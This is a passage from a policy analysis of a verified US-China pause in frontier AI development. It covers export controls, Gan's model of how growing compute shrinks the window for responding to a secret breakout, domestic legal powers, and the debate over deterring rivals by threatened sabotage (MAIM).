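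A model this simple cannot show how many months a chip shortage adds. It does suggest that Amodei's plan needs more sharing of incident data with Beijing, which he mentions only briefly. It also suggests that remarks such as "whoever wins AI, wins" do damage, because a larger prize for the winner leaves fewer situations where both sides would rationally agree to stop.

The effect on Chinese chip production is harder to judge. Chinese companies now buy domestic chips partly because foreign supply is unreliable, and each new American rule gives them more reason to do so. But Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and the controls on memory and lithography machines still hold its output far below Nvidia's. Controls on finished chips give Chinese designers more customers, while controls on tools and memory limit what those designers can make. Controls on tools and memory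 are therefore more useful for a pause, provided that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperate.

### Chips that nobody declares

Export controls give the owners of smuggled chips good reason to hide them. A Chinese company that declared smuggled H100s to inspectors would be admitting to a purchase that American law forbids, and might expose its supplier. An agreement would need some kind of amnesty, which Congress might dislike, or the inspectors' first count would be wrong.

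The new rule may make more Chinese computing power hard for American officials to track. When a Chinese company rents capacity in Malaysia, the data centre has records of the customer, and American officials can put pressure on the operator. If the company loses that capacity, it may buy Huawei chips at home, smuggle in Nvidia chips, or rent through a company with no visible link to China. Huawei chips are slower and have worse software, so total Chinese capacity could fall even as the hidden part grew.

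The controls also produce information that a pause would need. Chip factories have to establish who designed an advanced processor. Data centres have to know who owns their customers, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. These records, which no treaty requires, could be a starting point for the inventory, although Chinese inspectors would want a way to check them without relying on the US Commerce Department.

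### Trading chips for inspection

The United States could relax its controls as China admits inspectors, which would avoid the argument over which should come first. Lizzi Lee told the Los Angeles Times that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining "a tech chokepoint", and an exchange would address that fear directly. Amodei rules it out because he insists on keeping the controls, while Plan A would go further, with shared data centres and parity for China. Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of safety talks.

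Under Coe and Vaynman's condition for honest behaviour, trading access to chips for compliance would reduce the monitoring needed only if the higher reward outweighed any increase in the chance of cheating successfully in secret. In the earlier example, the reward for compliance was 20, the gain from cheating 100, the cost of an attempt 2 and the chance of secret success 10%, so monitors had to detect at least a third of attempts. If access to chips raised the reward to 30, they would need to detect only about 19%. But if the same chips also raised the chance of secret success to 15%, monitors would need to detect exactly a third, the same as without the trade.

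The exchange therefore works only if China can lose what it receives and cannot easily use it in secret. Washington can offer three quite different things.

| American offer | What inspectors could gain | Risk for Washington | Risk for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Serial numbers and access to the sites that hold them | China keeps the chips if the deal collapses | Chinese designers lose customers and foreign parts may hide tampering |
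| High-bandwidth memory | An upper limit on the AI chips built with it | Chinese chip production grows faster | Production depends on a supply that Washington can stop |
| Rented capacity outside China | Records of users and jobs | Chinese companies gain experience with large training runs | Foreign officials may see data and methods, and can end access at once |

Finished chips are the riskiest offer if they all arrive at once. At 50% of peak speed, 750,000 H200s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 31 days, while a batch of 75,000 would take ten months. Washington could release one batch at a time, each after the previous one passes inspection. China would still accumulate chips, and the threat to withhold the next batch would weaken as its stock grew.

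Offering to sell memory is more interesting because it would help inspectors count chips. Each of Huawei's 950DT chips uses four stacks of memory, so a sale of four million stacks could supply at most a million chips, and inspectors could compare that number with the chips in declared data centres. The method would become less useful as the Chinese memory maker CXMT improved, because inspectors would then have to count Chinese memory as well.

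Rented capacity is the easiest to take back, and Washington can already offer it under the November rule because officials decide licences case by case. They could approve large rentals on condition that the data centre kept a record of every job and let inspectors from both countries examine it. Chinese companies might accept this for ordinary commercial models. Beijing would be unlikely to accept it for military work or for its most important laboratories, so an exchange limited to rented chips would reveal nothing about the sites that worry Washington most.

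Whichever goods the deal covered, its failure could hurt both governments. China would have opened its factories and data centres to inspectors, so Washington would know which foreign parts Chinese production needed and could block them. The United States would have helped its rival catch up in return for inspections that might have missed a secret programme. Smaller exchanges would limit both losses, but they would also give each side less reason to stay in the deal.

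China would have reason to doubt that an American offer of chips in exchange for inspections would last. Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly widened its export rules, withdrawn a worldwide system before enforcing it, and banned and then allowed sales of the same chip within four months. Some senators want a say over every licence to sell advanced chips to China, and the next Congress may be stricter. If the deal relied on the president's discretion, a single new regulation could end it. China would probably want the chips delivered before inspections, while the United States would want the reverse. Only a sequence of small, simultaneous steps would avoid requiring either side to trust the other first.

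## How much time a secret violation leaves the other side

Under any deal, either government might later resume forbidden development in secret, known as a breakout. The other could respond by restarting its own programme, but only if it learned of the breakout before the violator gained a decisive advantage. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the time available to respond and asks how long this window stays wide enough to deter both sides from cheating. Gan finds that the window narrows during a pause even if neither side's AI improves, because both keep installing chips.

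The scenario has two countries, a leader and a follower. It begins when the leader's AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. This takeoff period would take the leader 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so more chips alone double research speed once a year.

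Most of the starting figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses six months for the lead and 12 months for the catch-up time.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The earlier calculation about using up a lead assumed that the follower's speed stays the same when the leader slows down. In practice, the follower also learns from the leader's methods and models, a process called diffusion. Lawfare gives the example of the Transformer, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI then used to overtake Google. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and slows down, so the leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead.

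In a simple version of the calculation, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. A gap of size *G* therefore shrinks by a + δG a month. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δG₀ ÷ a.

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 3.9 and δ is 13.2% a month, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months, but the rest takes another six because by then it depends mostly on its own research.

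In the full version, research accelerates as compute grows and models improve. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan infers that share, which nobody has measured, from the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time. In the simple version, the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

### Lengthening the lead

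Limits on the follower's hardware and better protection of the leader's methods would both lengthen the catch-up time. It rises from 12 months to 13.3 if the growth of the follower's research capacity halves, to 13.5 if the follower's own research slows by a quarter, and to 14.9 if the diffusion of the leader's methods halves.

Protecting methods looks more useful than restricting chips here mostly because the comparison cuts diffusion by more than it cuts the follower's own research. In the simple version, a 10% cut in either one adds about 0.6 months. Gan also leaves out what the measures would cost and whether they are feasible.

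The leader could spend the extra months on safety research. In the scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI or a comparable failure. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the chance falls to 29%. If the leader uses its longer lead to pause for longer, the chance falls to 24% with either hardware limit and to 18% with diffusion halved.

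A leader that slows down alone without stopping has to choose when to go slowly. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the risk a company may run each month, which would slow development most near the end of the takeoff period, when smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that such a cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing, because the leader would be slowest when models were most dangerous and the follower's less carefully developed models would catch up. Fixing the leader's research at 5% of its compute and safety work at 25% for the whole period lowers the chance to 41%. The disagreement is over whether the follower slows down too, and getting it to do so is also the reason for wanting an agreement.

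### Why each side would cheat

If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same and both can keep doing safety research. Gan values survival at 1 for each country and control over what follows at a further 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

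Multiplying what a country would have by its chance of survival, and subtracting the cost, gives four payoffs:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Break out without an answer: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Wait while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

In the table, the leader's payoff comes before the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
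|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

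### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Monitoring changes the choice because a government that discovers a breakout can restart its own programme. The violator then gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable with these payoffs, because the other government gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting while its rival pulls ahead.

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose an ongoing violation. If the response window is *w* months long, the violator escapes discovery for the whole window with a probability of e^(−mw). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

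3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence therefore requires

0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 findings a month,

or one about every 31 months on average.

There is also an upper limit, because monitoring costs money and each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed cost of 27 for each unit of *m*, neither would pay for more than

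1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month.

An agreement is possible only if both sides will pay for at least as much monitoring as deterrence requires. The most they will pay for equals the amount required when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months long, which is the critical window. If the window is shorter, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Meeting both conditions makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will race, even after signing the agreement and paying for the monitoring.

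### How growing compute closes the window

During an honest pause, neither country's AI gets more capable, so the follower still looks six months behind from outside. But companies keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research, so a follower that breaks the pause in the second year starts from the same capability with far more compute than it had when the pause began.

After 12 months of growth, the follower's own research would be twice as fast. This lowers *u* from 3.9 to 1.95, and the simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months. After 24 months, the follower's research would be four times as fast, and the catch-up time falls to 5.1 months. The full calculation gives slightly longer times.

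| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time a secret violation leaves the other side to respond reaches the critical length of 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but by month 24 the necessary monitoring reduces the agreement's value to each country to 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race. The agreement then fails because of the monitoring burden, although the gap between the two countries has not changed.

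A detection standard that is adequate on the first day can therefore become useless later. Suppose inspectors promise to find any breakout within a year, and the follower starts one in month 12. If they find it ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower caught up after 8.61 months. Negotiators would need to write a standard that becomes stricter as compute grows.

The two states could also shorten the pause. If the remaining term is shorter than the catch-up time, the leader restarts on schedule before a secret programme can overtake it. In the main example, a 36-month pause, this protects the leader from month 31.8. By the same reasoning, a pause of just under 12 months would protect it from the start, although the follower could still narrow the gap by cheating. Each extension would raise the problem again, with more chips on both sides. Gan does not model repeated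 renewals.

### What moves the date

Each entry in the table is the last month in which cooperation is still worthwhile. Cheaper monitoring helps most. The table also shows the effect of a delay between discovering a breakout and restarting, when a government might be checking the evidence, arguing about it or rebuilding research teams.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
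|---|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed cost | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Assumed cost | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the assumed cost | Never | Never | Never |

The 31.8 in the top row is the point when the scheduled restart takes effect, so cheap monitoring with an immediate response would cover the entire pause. At the assumed cost, a two-month delay in responding brings the date forward by eight months. Governments could save some of that time by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a restart.

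How fast compute grows matters about as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable month would be 10.9. Stretching the takeoff period from 18 months to 36 hardly matters, since the last workable month would move only to 19.1.

Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, which may be too fast. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan takes the rate from growth in the compute used to train machine-learning models since the early 2010s, not from the number of installed chips. The world's stock of AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, growth in training compute should slow too, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before they pay for the next one. If growth were 2.6-fold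 a year, the agreement in Gan's scenario would last several months longer.

The two governments can also make cooperation more valuable by requiring both countries to do the same safety research and having inspectors confirm it. In the main example, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. With this requirement, the simulated chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10% risk of cooperating raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months and the last workable month becomes 25.5. The gain disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

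Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader, but the leader's compute also grows during a pause. If a secret American programme became decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, China's time to respond would shrink faster than America's, and the agreement would fail in month 12.4.

### Rivals of similar strength

An agreement between more equal countries would end sooner. For this case, Gan assumes that the follower is still six months behind but has stronger research of its own, so it depends less on copying.

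| Speed of the follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the monitoring cost would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, which would make even an agreement with such a follower possible at first.

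The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, while estimates put American compute at five to ten times China's. Under the rule that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, and assuming equally good researchers, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at 32% of the leader's speed, and one with a fifth at 45%. The table suggests that an agreement with either country would last less than eight months.

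However, these figures assume that the follower devotes its full normal research programme to the breakout, which inspectors would probably notice. A covert programme with a tenth of the follower's usual compute would work at about a third of the speed, and by the simple formula it would need around 20 months to catch up. The main example therefore fairly describes a China that has a tenth of America's compute and secretly diverts about a sixth of that.

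If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the violator ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. How long the agreement could last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would last until month 12.4. If it is nine months, the agreement would last until month 5.7, and if it is six, the agreement could not begin. This is a problem for Plan A, which would let Chinese companies catch up with American ones before the pause. Forethought raises the related objection that China would be in a much stronger position to win the race if the deal collapsed.

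A follower that expects a smaller share of control has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating. If the leader would have 55% of control instead of half, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60% it falls to 2.9, and at 45% it rises to 25.7. An American offer that promised to preserve America's lead would therefore be harder to enforce, as well as harder for Beijing to accept.

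### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption, and doubling it rules out an agreement. The exact dates are therefore illustrations, but the window shrinks because compute grows.

Deterrence in this sense is also much weaker than most governments would want. With just enough monitoring to make honesty pay, inspectors would discover a breakout in time only 32% of the time, and it would succeed the other 68%. Cheating is unattractive because being caught costs a lot, not because it is likely to fail. A government that wanted at most a 10% chance of success would need

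ln(10) ÷ 12 = 0.19 findings a month

at the start of the pause, about three and a half times what either side would pay for. Even the maximum of 0.056 would leave a breakout with a 51% chance of success. A leader that thought its rival might gamble, or might misjudge the odds, could reasonably refuse such terms.

The calculation also treats being overtaken as losing, which the scenario alone does not support. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower overtakes it for a time. The leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6, because the follower can no longer copy once it is ahead and its own research is much slower. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something lasting, such as a crippling cyberattack. RAND researchers model when economic feedback turns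 a temporary lead into a durable one, and track gaps in deployment and hardware as well as in technology. A follower with better models might struggle to exploit them if it had far fewer chips.

If the scenario's own risks replace the assumed ones, a race from the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. For a leader that discovered a breakout, restarting would recover half of the control, worth 2, but the leader would survive only a fifth of the time, so the expected gain is 0.4. The extra cost of development alone is 0.6, so the leader would do better to keep waiting. No amount of monitoring would deter a follower that knew this.

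Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable by month 6.1. Meanwhile, the follower's window for a breakout shrinks, and the agreement becomes too expensive in month 10.4. The threat would therefore sustain the agreement for only about four months, and something else would have to keep both sides from cheating for the first six.

A less dangerous takeoff would not solve the problem. If a full-speed takeoff had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of the 75% in the main scenario, the leader would be willing to restart from the first day. But because avoiding a race would be worth less to both countries, they would abandon the agreement almost immediately, in month 0.1, at the assumed monitoring cost. At half that cost, the agreement would last until month 5.3.

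The benefits of pausing depend on an equally fragile assumption, that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, but the chance is 79% if the follower's programme continues.

Other simplifications could make an agreement look harder or easier than it would be. Governments that expect to renew a deal many times have more reason to honour it. But Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real intelligence may be ambiguous or too secret to reveal.

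### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Accumulated chips would also make progress more abrupt once the pause ended. Plan A is especially vulnerable to this because it restrains software but lets compute grow. Forethought estimates that the world would have about a hundred times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and a hundred times as much in 2040 as in 2033. Larsen and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress of AI that improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than in 2030 if the pause collapsed in 2033, and around 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

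Gan assumes that a hundredfold increase in compute makes research only ten times faster, instead of 25. Even so, in the main example, a leader that restarts after 36 months covers the 18-month takeoff period in only 3.6 months.

Better algorithms could also accumulate, since companies would publish even the methods that governments had forbidden them to use. Forethought points out that a violator could apply all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would acquire enough chips to attempt their own intelligence explosion. A government that feared any of them might finish within a week would be tempted to act first.

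How much harm a failed pause could do depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If extinction was already 99% likely, a faster race could hardly make things worse. If it was 10% likely, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, a failed pause could do great harm by removing that shortage.

Gan's low figures for catastrophe after a long pause do not account for this danger. The risk in the scenario depends on how capable the models are, how many months people are exposed to them, how many steps developers take to stronger models, and how much they know about safety. Taking those steps faster leaves less time to learn between them, but it adds no other risk and shortens the exposure. The 2.3% chance after a 36-month pause therefore depends on three years of safety research still applying when 18 months of progress happen in 3.6 months.

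Plan A's remedy is to destroy new data centres if the deal fails. Forethought leans towards having governments stop the growth of hardware instead and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, mainly because this is easier to reverse. Governments that later wanted more chips could build them, whereas few would agree to demolish valuable data centres and factories.

But progress through software may be less safe. With less compute, developers may have to rely on smaller models that reason in a form people cannot follow, instead of large models that reason in readable text. New algorithms also leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which approach is better.

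### Freezing compute growth

In the scenario, stopping the growth of compute stops the clock. Suppose the follower breaks out *d* months into the pause. After another *v* months, its monthly progress is

a × e^(γ(d + v)) × p + δ × G,

where γ is the growth rate of its research capacity, *p* is the productivity of its current models in research, and *G* is the remaining gap. The date of the breakout affects only the exponential term. If γ is zero, that term is always 1 and *d* drops out, so a breakout in the fifth year takes exactly as long as one on the first day. Gan's proof that the window eventually shrinks to nothing accordingly requires γ to be greater than zero.

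With the other numbers unchanged, a freeze from the first day would hold the window at about 15 months, longer than the original 12 because the follower could not add chips during its breakout either. Deterrence would then always require about 0.025 findings a month, less than half of what the two sides would pay for. A freeze in month 12 would hold the window at around 10 months. A freeze in month 24 would be too late, because it would hold the window at about 6.6 months, just below the critical length.

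Slower growth would also help a great deal. Plan A projects annual growth of about 26% to 100% for 2034 to 2040, the period that includes its pause, according to Forethought, compared with fourfold growth in the main example. At 60% a year, the last workable month in Gan's equations would come roughly four to five and a half years into a pause, close to the five years planned in Plan A. The comparison is rough because Plan A's pause would begin at the level of top human experts, while the pause in the equations begins with the Automated Coder. The two countries would also be more equal by then, which would shorten the time again.

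The window depends on growth in the compute a violator could use secretly. If inspectors could reliably keep new chips out of a covert programme, declared data centres could expand without shortening the window, though they would still make a race faster if the agreement collapsed. Small errors in reported factory output could let enough chips through to shorten it. If China had 17,000 hidden H100-equivalents at the start and under-reported Huawei's output by 88,000 a year, its covert stock would grow sixfold in the first year, faster than the growth that ends the agreement in month 18.9.

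## Enforcing the terms at home, against a violator and in third countries

Accurate counts would give each government time to respond to a violation, but each would also need the power to do so. Before either could hold its rival to a pause, it would have to make its own companies pause, and neither has a law that clearly lets it do that.

### What each government can order its companies to do

China's rules apply mainly to public AI services, so a training run for internal use probably falls outside them. Zhao told The Indian Express that some of these services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch, and that duties such as labelling AI-generated content continue afterwards. For those services, officials therefore know which company to hold responsible and can refuse permission before launch.

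Beijing can probably act faster than its written rules suggest. This year its officials kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200, so they could also tell a few large laboratories to stop training. Beijing has less control over small firms, as foam makers' illegal use of CFC-11 showed. A private order would also give foreigners nothing to check, so Washington would want a published rule, backed by penalties, that covered every training run above the agreed size, including runs by the army and by companies with no public service.

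American officials have used their powers to control finished models, but no existing power plainly covers training. Their secret licensing system and the export controls that took Mythos and Fable off the market both apply to the release of models. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily and could withdraw its consent. The Illinois law will require audits from 2028 but does not cap compute.

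Scher and colleagues list older American laws that could serve as models for restricting research. Under the rule on "deemed exports", a company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign person. The State Department used its arms regulations to restrict cryptography until 1996. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. The strictest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it.

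Most of these laws restrict who may receive certain information. A company that trained a larger model in its own data centre and told no outsiders would probably break none of them. Extending the nuclear rule to AI research would also invite a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech.

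Congress would therefore need to pass a new law that, at a minimum, requires a licence for large training runs, lets an agency inspect data centres and shut down a run, sets penalties, and admits Chinese inspectors to private property. In their draft, Scher and colleagues also propose that each government have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes forbidden work, and offers a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A cap on compute would be easier to defend in court than a ban on research, because it restricts the use of machines and leaves people free to write what they like. A statute would also be harder for a later president to undo than an executive order, which would matter to Beijing after the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

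### Responses to a violation

A government that suspected its rival of cheating could respond with anything from a private question to an attack. Scher and colleagues set deadlines for the first two responses in the table. The other times are rough estimates.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the government that uses it | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Small, though it may expose a source | Yes, but it carries no penalty |
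| Inspection on demand | Access within 24 hours of approval | Embarrassment if inspectors find nothing | Only if the accused cannot block it |
| Sanctions | Weeks to impose, months or years to hurt | Lost trade | Yes, if they are limited |
| Loss of chip supply | Immediate for new chips, no effect on installed ones | Lost sales, and less leverage later | Yes for Washington; Beijing has few chips to withhold |
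| Resuming its own programme | Months | The end of the pause and a dangerous race | Only if racing looks better than falling behind |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Retaliation, and loss of secret access to the rival's systems | Yes for cyberattacks, less so for physical damage |
| Force | Hours to days | Possible nuclear war | Hardly, between nuclear powers |

The five-day deadline for an explanation is half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because digital work moves quickly. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can request an inspection. Once the Executive Council approves it, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials can watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave. The host could not empty a large data centre of its chips in a day, but it could delete records and copy a model elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore find it easier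 to prove that a secret cluster existed than to prove what it had trained.

Approval is the weak point because it requires a consensus of the council, so either of the two founding members could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow such a veto. The accused state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than twenty of these inspections a year. Negotiators could solve the approval problem by giving each of the two governments a fixed number of inspections that need nobody's consent.

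If the council confirms a violation, it can order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions," which include sabotage. But a council of two would rarely condemn one of its members. In practice each government would reach its own verdict, and the draft allows for this by giving both governments everything the agreement's technical body learns.

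Sanctions and a chip embargo are more useful for preventing a violation than for stopping one. The threat of sanctions helped produce the 2015 pledge on hacking, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Resuming one's own programme would not stop the violator either. A government that wanted to halt a secret project would have to either damage it or persuade its rival to close it.

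### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal for using that threat is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. If each side expects this, neither gains much by racing. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

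The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, which threatened retaliation after a nuclear attack. MAIM instead threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. A state would start by covertly interfering with a rival's training and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier projects are currently easy targets because they need large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

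States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against the German nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to the attacker's.

The threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects lacks a clear trigger. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the equivalent for AI is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers struggle to predict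 what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but the threat is weak without inspections already in place, because states would not know when to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague red line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. Talks could make the red line clearer, and small acts of sabotage could serve as warnings.

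The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because a blackout is sudden and impossible to overlook, whereas companies automate research gradually. Even Amodei, who runs one of these companies, gives only a rough date for the start of the change.

Under a compute pause, an undeclared data centre or a forbidden training run would be a better trigger for sabotage than automated research, because it is a definite violation and comes much earlier. MIRI similarly recommends moving the line to chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that verification would let states enforce earlier and more precise limits. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as a last resort for enforcing an inspected agreement than as a substitute for one.

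**Limited damage.** MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroys a share *s* of a violator's chips and the violator can't replace them, a run takes

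1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as long. A loss of 11% would lengthen a 100-day run to 112 days. To stretch it to a year, the attacker would have to destroy 73% of the chips. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and both programmes continued more slowly.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Those targets make up a whole national industry, but a covert programme under a pause might occupy only a few sites and would be easier to destroy if the attacker knew where they were.

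**Escalation.** Mazarr, who writes for the research organisation RAND, fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and that a misjudgement could start a war. Better defences might increase the danger. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, ballistic missiles would be the only remaining threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these risks come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. They would reduce the risks through agreed escalation steps, talks about red lines and mutual inspection, and they regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression. Their reply is fair if the alternative is an unrestricted race, but weaker if it is an inspected pause in which both sides give up sabotage except against a proven violation.

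Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But a further danger is that the victim may blame the wrong attacker. AI systems now break into computers on their own, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July could look like foreign sabotage for days, especially if it hit a laboratory during a dispute over compliance.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely such threats are to slow AI by six months or more. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would take action damaging enough to cause the delay, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is

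0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These figures are personal guesses about a race without an agreement. A signed pause might raise the second figure, since China could point to a broken promise.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and say that they do not aim to slow progress. Hiding and dispersing sites would make a later pause harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Remote data centres, away from cities and military bases, would suit inspectors, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM favour them too.

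### Restraining countries outside the agreement

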